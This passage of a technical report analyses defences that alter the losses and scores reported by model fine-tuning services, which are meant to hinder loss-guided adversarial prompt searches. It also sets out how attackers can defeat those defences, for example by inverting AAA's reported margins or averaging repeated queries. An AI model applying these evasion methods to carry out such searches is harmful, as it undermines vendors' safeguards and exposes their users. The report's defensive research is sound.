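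A much stronger attack follows from the formulas. In the first interval, a reported margin above 1.8 can come only from the upper branch, and one below 1.8 only from the lower branch. A reported margin of 0.52 therefore corresponds to a true margin of about 4.26. The other intervals work the same way and don't overlap. An attacker who knew the interval width and the 0.3 could convert every reported margin back into the true one and run the ordinary attack, so the defence depends on keeping those two numbers secret.

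### What the theorem proves

Fu and colleagues proved a limit on how often the standard attack can succeed, even with unlimited queries. The proof covers a simplified version of the defence that picks the upper branch at random with probability p. It makes three assumptions:

- The attacker changes the image by no more than a fixed amount at each step.
- A change of that size always moves the margin by less than some number ε.
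- The original image has a margin at least as large as one interval, whose width is τ.

Under these assumptions, the attacker has to cross a whole interval in steps smaller than ε. If the attacker ever accepts an image on the lower branch before reaching the end, every better image within reach looks worse, and the attack is stuck. Success therefore requires the upper branch every time, which gives

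probability of success ≤ p^k, where k is (τ − ε)/ε rounded down

With p = 0.5, τ = 6 and ε = 0.5, k is 11 and the attack's chance of success is at most 1 in 2,048. With ε = 2, k is 2 and the limit rises to 25%. If a single step can move the margin by more than 3, k is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

The theorem also assumes an attacker who doesn't adapt. Against the random version, an adaptive attacker could submit the same image until both possible reports appeared, then always use the higher one, which falls as the image improves. This takes an average of three queries per image at p = 0.5 (the paper gives five). Fu and colleagues therefore recommend the version with fixed stripes. It performed almost identically to the random version in their tests, but the proof doesn't strictly apply to it.

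### Gradient Confusion

Gradient Confusion alters the whole list of probabilities, not just the margin. For each query, the service calculates how the raw scores would respond to small changes in the image. It then looks for a nearby list of probabilities that would lead an attacker to change the image in the wrong direction. The same image always gets the same answer, so averaging repeated queries doesn't help.

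These calculations add about 15% to the classifier's running time. The defence also changes the scores more than the others do. On ImageNet, the absolute changes to the probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, out of a possible 2, compared with 0.26 for noise on the raw scores and 0.28 for AAA.

Javeri and colleagues measured the angle between the true direction of improvement and the direction indicated by the altered scores. The angle averaged about 25 to 28 degrees during Square attacks on ten CIFAR-10 images, compared with 8 to 10 for AAA. An angle of 27 degrees makes an attacker misjudge about 15% of very small random steps (27/180). A greedy search could probably survive that many random mistakes, though consistent ones may do more damage. Javeri and colleagues acknowledge that the angles don't prove why the defence works.

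They also tested two adapted attacks on a different classifier, using ImageNet photographs. The attack that averaged ten queries succeeded on 24.0% of images, and the one that switched direction succeeded on 30.1%, which they treat as the worst case. But the ordinary Square attack had succeeded on 33.8% with the same classifier, so if the limit on pixel changes was the same, both adaptations made the attack less effective. AAA also did better than Gradient Confusion against the ordinary attack on this classifier, limiting its success rate to 26.7%.

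The query limit may explain part of this. Javeri and colleagues stopped attacks after 1,000 queries. Dashtbani and colleagues allowed 10,000 when they used direction switching to beat AAA-sine, and their successful attacks took 2,946 queries on average. A limit of 1,000 would have stopped many of those attacks before they succeeded.

### From images to prompts

All the defences that alter only the scores rely on most users caring mainly about the label. A classifier's margin can be badly distorted while its label for a photo, such as "cat", stays the same. A fine-tuning service has no such label to preserve, because the loss is the output the developer wants. Under AAA-linear with an interval of 6, a training run whose loss fell from 2.0 to 0.2 would appear to have a loss rising from 4.0 to 5.8.

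If a vendor used narrower intervals, wide enough to cover the differences between candidate prompts but small compared with the fall in loss during training, rounding to those intervals would be better than using AAA-linear. Rounding gives an error of at most half an interval, while AAA-linear's error can approach a full one. Rounding also destroys the information inside each interval, whereas an attacker who knows how AAA-linear works can recover that information from its output. A misleading loss is better than a rounded one only against attackers who trust it. Labunets and colleagues compared Gemini's reported losses with known log probabilities before relying on them, and that check would probably have exposed a reversed loss.

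Gradient Confusion would be even harder to adapt. It needs derivatives of the scores with respect to the input, which exist for images because pixel values, unlike tokens, can change by tiny amounts. A service could calculate derivatives for the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, but replacing a token jumps from one vector to another, and the slope at the first may be a poor guide to the loss at the second. A service that returns one loss also has no list of probabilities to rearrange. A smooth function of the loss alone can steepen, flatten or reverse its slope, as AAA does, but can't otherwise change the slope's direction.

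Jumps in the loss also weaken the theorem behind Dashed Line Defense. The theorem's limit is strong only when each step moves the score by much less than an interval. If one token replacement can lower the loss by more than half an interval, the theorem guarantees no protection. A prompt search tries hundreds of replacements to find a drop that large.

A typical attack on a text classifier removes each word in turn to see which ones affect the score most, then replaces those with synonyms. To defend against this, Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, add noise between the model's layers, because replacing words at random can change its answers too much. They show that small noise of this kind gives each word's importance score an approximately normal error, so the attacker may choose the wrong words. A fine-tuning service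 could add noise between layers when computing its reported loss, but this would affect a prompt search much as adding normal noise to the loss itself would.

The image results may understate the protection against prompt search in one respect. The attacks by Javeri and colleagues succeed if the classifier gives any wrong label, whereas a prompt search aims for one particular output. Chen and colleagues tested both kinds of goal on CIFAR-10. After 2,500 queries, AAA-linear kept 80.6% of images correctly labelled when any wrong label would do, and 91.6% when the attacker needed a specific one. The undefended classifier kept only 2.8% against the specific-label attack, so the defence made an even larger difference there.

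However, the search on Gemini had far more scores to work with. It collected 90,000 losses per task, enough to score 9,000 candidates ten times each, while the tests of AAA, Dashed Line and Gradient Confusion mostly allowed 1,000 to 2,500 queries per image. More queries alone don't always help much. When Dashtbani and colleagues raised the limit from 1,000 to 10,000, the success rate of ordinary Square against AAA-sine rose only from 44.0% to 46.2%. The large gains came when the attacker also changed the rule for deciding which images to keep.

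## What developers lose when the loss is altered

Labunets and colleagues see a basic conflict between usefulness and security in fine-tuning services, because the detailed figures that help developers train a model also help attackers search for prompts. But developers and attackers don't always need the same detail. No published experiment seems to have measured how an altered loss affects developers' decisions, so estimates of what developers lose have to come from vendors' documentation and from calculation.

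### What a job returns

OpenAI's *Jobs*, a reference page for programmers, lists three losses for each saved copy of a model: one for the training batch, one for a sample of the validation examples and one for the whole validation set. Each comes with a token accuracy, the share of tokens in the desired outputs that the model predicted correctly. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes similar figures for a service that tunes several OpenAI models. Amazon, Oracle and NVIDIA describe their figures in *Analyze the results of a model customization job*, *Hyperparameters for Fine-Tuning a Model in Generative AI* and *Checking Your Customization Job Metrics*, respectively.

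| Service | Training loss | Validation loss | Other figures | Saved copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Every step | Sample and whole set | Token accuracy | Last three epochs |
| Microsoft | Every step | Every epoch | Token accuracy | Last three epochs |
| Google | Every step, live | During the job | Token accuracy, number of tokens | Yes, unless switched off |
| Amazon | Every step | For some models | Perplexity | None listed |
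| Oracle | Every 10 steps by default | Used for early stopping | Accuracy | None listed |
| NVIDIA | Every 10 steps | Every epoch | None listed | None listed |

Some of these entries may become outdated. Google Cloud lists its metrics for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but its sample code tunes Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with customers' fine-tuned versions of them, on January 14, 2027.

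Altering only the training loss would do little to stop an attacker, who could use an exact perplexity or validation loss instead. OpenAI can also send a job's metrics to Weights & Biases, an outside service for tracking experiments. A vendor would therefore have to alter all of these loss metrics before reporting them or sending them to an outside service.

Token accuracy is much coarser than loss. In Microsoft's example, a model that predicts five of six tokens correctly has an accuracy of 0.83. For a single 20-token output, accuracy can change only in steps of 0.05, so most candidates in a prompt search would probably tie. But the service normally scores each token as if the model had written all the earlier ones correctly, so accuracy can rise when a candidate makes later tokens more likely, even if the model's visible answer doesn't change. A vendor that added noise to the loss but reported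 exact accuracy would still give the attacker a coarse score without noise.

### Noticing a broken job

Faulty examples or an unsuitable learning rate can make training fail, and the developer then sees the loss stay flat, rise or suddenly jump. Oracle recommends checking the data and the learning rate if the loss isn't falling as expected. Microsoft lets customers pause a job and keep a usable copy of the model. Developers don't need a very precise loss to decide whether to make those checks or pause a job. If the loss should fall from 2.0 to 0.2, for example, knowing it to within a few tenths is enough.

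Suppose the service adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every reported training loss. A single report is nearly useless, but the average of 100 reports has an error of 1/√100, or 0.1. A developer who averages the first 100 steps and the last 100 could easily see that the loss had fallen from about 1.9 to about 0.3.

Large jobs usually produce enough reports for this. Microsoft's automatic setting makes each batch 0.2% of the training examples, up to a maximum of 256. Any dataset of 500 to 128,000 examples therefore gets about 500 steps per epoch, or five averages of 100 steps each. (For 4,000 examples, the rule gives batches of eight, which matches the OpenAI customer's result file.)

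A fall in loss is much harder to see in short jobs. The next table compares the average loss over the first quarter of a job with the average over the last quarter, again with a noise scale of 1. A fall counts as clear if it is at least three times the standard error.

| Job | Losses reported | Smallest clear fall |
|---|---|---|
| 50 examples, one epoch, batches of four | 13 | 2.4 |
| 12 examples, eight epochs, batches of four | 24 | 1.7 |
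| 12 examples, eight epochs, batches of one | 96 | 0.87 |
| 4,000 examples, three epochs, batches of eight | 1,500 | 0.22 |

If the loss fell steadily from 2.0 to 0.2, the two averages would differ by about 1.35. That fall would be clear in the last two jobs but not in the first two. Increasing the batch size from one to four doubles the smallest fall that would be clear in the 12-example job, because the job then produces a quarter as many loss reports.

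These figures leave out the variation a loss curve already has because some batches are harder than others. If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.5, adding noise with a scale of 0.5 doubles the number of steps a developer has to average for the same precision. A noise scale of 1 multiplies the number of steps by five.

Natural variation between batches helps developers when the service rounds the loss. If batch losses are roughly normal and their standard deviation is at least half the rounding step, the average of many rounded losses is almost the same as the average of the exact ones. The variation spreads the losses across rounding boundaries, much as adding noise before rounding would. But this stops working as the losses approach zero. If the service rounded to whole numbers, a developer could follow a fall from 4 to 1 but would see only zeros once every batch was below 0.5.

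### Spotting overfitting and deciding when to stop

When a model overfits, its training loss keeps falling while its validation loss levels off or rises. Microsoft suggests using fewer epochs or a lower learning rate in response. It reports the full validation loss only once per epoch, so a three-epoch job gives the developer three values rather than a long series to average.

Suppose the true validation losses after each of three epochs are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.55, so the copy of the model saved after the second epoch is best. If each reported value has an error of 0.1, the third copy looks better than the second about 36% of the time. The second copy has the lowest reported loss only 55% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice. An error of this size would barely affect a developer's view of the training curve, but it can hide a validation difference of 0.05.

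How much the noise matters depends on the size of the validation set, because even an exact validation loss is an average over a sample of examples. Suppose the difference between two copies' losses varies across examples with a standard deviation of 0.2. The average difference then has a sampling error of 0.063 with 10 examples and 0.02 with 100. With 10 examples, a difference of 0.05 could easily be chance, so noise removes little useful information. With 100 examples, exact losses would probably identify the better copy, but noise of 0.1 would often prevent that.

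Developers need little precision in the loss. OpenAI's sample record gives a validation loss of 0.134. Suppose this is the last of three, after 0.151 and 0.128. Rounded to two decimal places, the losses become 0.15, 0.13 and 0.13. The developer can no longer tell which of the last two copies of the model is better, but a difference of 0.006 will seldom matter.

Automatic early stopping depends on even smaller differences in loss. For Claude 3 models, AWS sets the default minimum improvement in validation loss at 0.001, and customers can choose any value from 0 to 0.1. For Cohere's Command models, the default is 0.01. AWS lists no early-stopping setting for its own Nova models, but Oracle's service has one. If a developer applied a threshold of 0.001 to losses with an error of 0.1, a true improvement of 0.05 would miss the threshold more than a third of the time.

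The service can avoid this problem by applying the stopping rule to the exact loss and telling the customer only the point at which training stopped. If a job can run for at most 10 epochs and the service checks once per epoch, there are 10 possible stopping points, so the customer learns at most 3.3 bits of information. By comparison, each job in the Gemini attack returned about 1,000 losses.

### Choosing between settings

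Developers often run several fine-tuning jobs to find the best settings. Microsoft, for example, suggests trying learning-rate multipliers between 0.02 and 0.2. The results may be close, and some of the differences will be due to chance.

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 2,100 times across four tasks. Within each task, they changed only the random seeds, which set the order of the examples and the starting values of some weights. The results varied substantially, and many runs on the small datasets failed partway through. They measured task performance rather than loss, and used a much smaller model than today's services offer, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the results show why a developer shouldn't read much into a small difference between two jobs.

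If chance differences between identical jobs have a standard deviation of v, and the service adds noise with scale σ, the number of jobs needed for a given precision rises by a factor of

(v² + σ²) / v²

Noise a third as large as v requires 11% more jobs. Noise equal to v doubles the number of jobs, and noise three times as large as v multiplies it by ten. The developer pays for every extra job, so even moderate noise can be costly.

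Adding noise to the loss also leads developers to choose worse settings. Suppose ten settings have true validation losses with a spread of 0.05. With exact losses, the best would beat the average by about 0.077. If each reported loss has an error of 0.1, the setting with the lowest reported loss beats the average by only 0.034, although it appears to beat it by 0.17. The same calculation applies to a greedy search, so if the ratio of noise to spread is the same, a developer choosing between settings loses the same share of the benefit as an attacker choosing between candidates.

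### Letting the service choose

Privacy researchers have studied how to choose the best of several noisy results without revealing too much about the data. If each of 20 training runs satisfies differential privacy at level ε, publishing all their scores could bring the total privacy loss to 20ε under basic composition. Liu and Talwar (2019), in *Private Selection from Private Candidates*, proved that publishing only the best result can satisfy differential privacy at level 3ε. Their procedure tests a randomly chosen setting, then either stops, with a fixed probability, or repeats. When it stops, it returns the best result it has found.

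The number of runs has to be random. If it were always 20, a poor best score would mean that all 20 runs had gone badly, and one record could change the probability of that by a factor of up to e^(20ε). With random stopping, a poor best score can also come from a short series of runs, so it reveals much less. *Hyperparameter Tuning with Rényi Differential Privacy* (Papernot and Steinke, 2021) extends the result to other ways of drawing the number of runs and shows that choosing settings from ordinary, non-private runs can leak information about individual records.

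The saving could make a noised validation loss much more useful. Suppose a vendor wants to protect each of 1,000 validation examples with a total ε of 1, and clips losses at 10. If it published 20 scores, each could use an ε of only 0.05, and the Laplace noise would have a standard deviation of 0.28. If it made 20 runs on average and published only the winner, each run could use an ε of 1/3, and the standard deviation would fall to 0.042. A difference of 0.05 in loss would then have a reasonable chance of affecting which run was chosen.

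Random stopping can end a developer's search too early. With an average of 20 runs, there is a 5% chance of stopping after the first and a 23% chance of stopping within five. The developer also wouldn't see the losing scores, which could show whether the winner was clearly better or just lucky.

A vendor would have to limit this service to choosing training settings. If it also chose between alternative training or validation examples, an attacker could submit candidates and receive the best one, which is what a greedy search needs. Honest developers who want to compare versions of their data would also lose that option.

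### Honest jobs that look like a search

Noise hinders attackers more than developers because attackers need to detect smaller differences in loss. The number of noisy reports needed to measure a difference to a given relative precision is proportional to the inverse square of that difference, so measuring a gap of 0.1 between two candidate prompts takes 324 times as many reports as measuring a fall of 1.8 in a training curve.

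But a developer comparing two versions of a model may need to detect a loss difference of 0.05, which is smaller than the gap between those two candidates. Adding less noise to averages over many examples would help, but attackers could exploit that by submitting copies of one candidate.

Small fine-tuning jobs also resemble an adversarial prompt search. OpenAI illustrates its service with a file of 10 examples, trained in batches of one for 10 epochs. The prompts are weather questions that differ only in the American city named. A filter designed to catch files of nearly identical candidate prompts could easily reject this file.

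Vendors could hide detailed losses for the smallest jobs without depriving developers of much. Microsoft accepts jobs with 10 examples but warns that so few won't noticeably change the model's responses. OpenAI sees improvements with 50 to 100 examples, and Google Cloud recommends at least 100 to 500. A developer with 10 examples is probably checking that the file works, and a message that training finished would be almost as useful as the losses. Hiding them wouldn't stop an attacker who submits 1,000 examples at a time, but it would prevent attackers from using small jobs to get around rules designed for large ones.

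### Alternatives to exact losses

If a vendor reported losses only at the end of each epoch, developers could still choose between saved copies of the model, but they would notice a broken job later. Amazon's Nova models train for two epochs by default, so half the job would be over before the first report. An automatic warning that the loss had stopped falling would limit the waste and reveal far less than reporting the loss at every step.

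Reporting every 10 steps, as Oracle and NVIDIA do, is a milder change. Reporting the average loss over those 10 steps would be better than reporting only the loss at every tenth step. The average uses all the batches, so it gives the developer a smoother curve and reduces each candidate's effect on the reported value to a tenth. Reporting only every tenth loss would hide nine batches out of ten but leave the remaining losses exact.

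Requiring a minimum validation-set size would reduce each example's effect on the reported loss. Google Cloud's documentation instead gives a maximum of 5,000 examples, or 30% of the training set for larger validation sets, while its *Tuning API* page gives a maximum of 256. A moderate minimum needn't exclude many useful comparisons. If the difference between two copies' losses has a standard deviation of 0.2 across examples, as before, a developer needs 64 validation examples for a difference of 0.05 to be twice its standard error. With smaller sets, the developer would often get the wrong answer even from exact losses.

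A developer with only 50 examples still couldn't meet a minimum of 64 for validation, and Cohere's default of reserving 20% of the data would give them only 10 validation examples. They would have to write more examples or do without a validation loss. An attacker could also meet the minimum with copies of one example, so a minimum works best alongside noise or a limit on the number of loss reports.

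The noise could instead depend on the validation file. The service would generate one error from the file and a secret key, and add it to every validation loss it reported for that file. A developer comparing epochs or settings normally uses the same file throughout, so the error would cancel out and the differences would be exact. An attacker comparing candidates would have to change the file, and each version would have a different error. The attacker could average over small variations of the file, or estimate a file's error by training the model until its true loss was almost zero. Either method would need more jobs, and each job would give only one average. This scheme seems better for developers than fresh noise, but nobody seems to have tested it, and the service would also have to hide or heavily alter the training losses.

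Developers can also judge the finished model without using the loss. OpenAI recommends setting up task-specific tests before fine-tuning. Google's *Gemini Tuning updates* describes how customers can add their own measures to a tuning job, such as whether the model's output is valid JSON, a common data format. To keep such a feature safe, the vendor would have to give the customer's code the model's text but not its probabilities.

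These tests measure what the developer cares about, but they are less sensitive than the loss. If a model answers 80% of 100 test questions correctly, the standard error is four percentage points, so the tests cannot fully replace the loss for developers who need to make close comparisons.

A vendor could offer exact losses to vetted accounts. Labunets and colleagues note that most vendors let anyone sign up as a developer. Requiring a verified identity and a history of ordinary use would make it harder to spread a search over many free accounts, and would give the vendor someone to hold responsible. It wouldn't stop an attacker who took over a trusted account. It would also disadvantage new and small developers, who are the least likely to have an established record and often have too little data to average out the noise.
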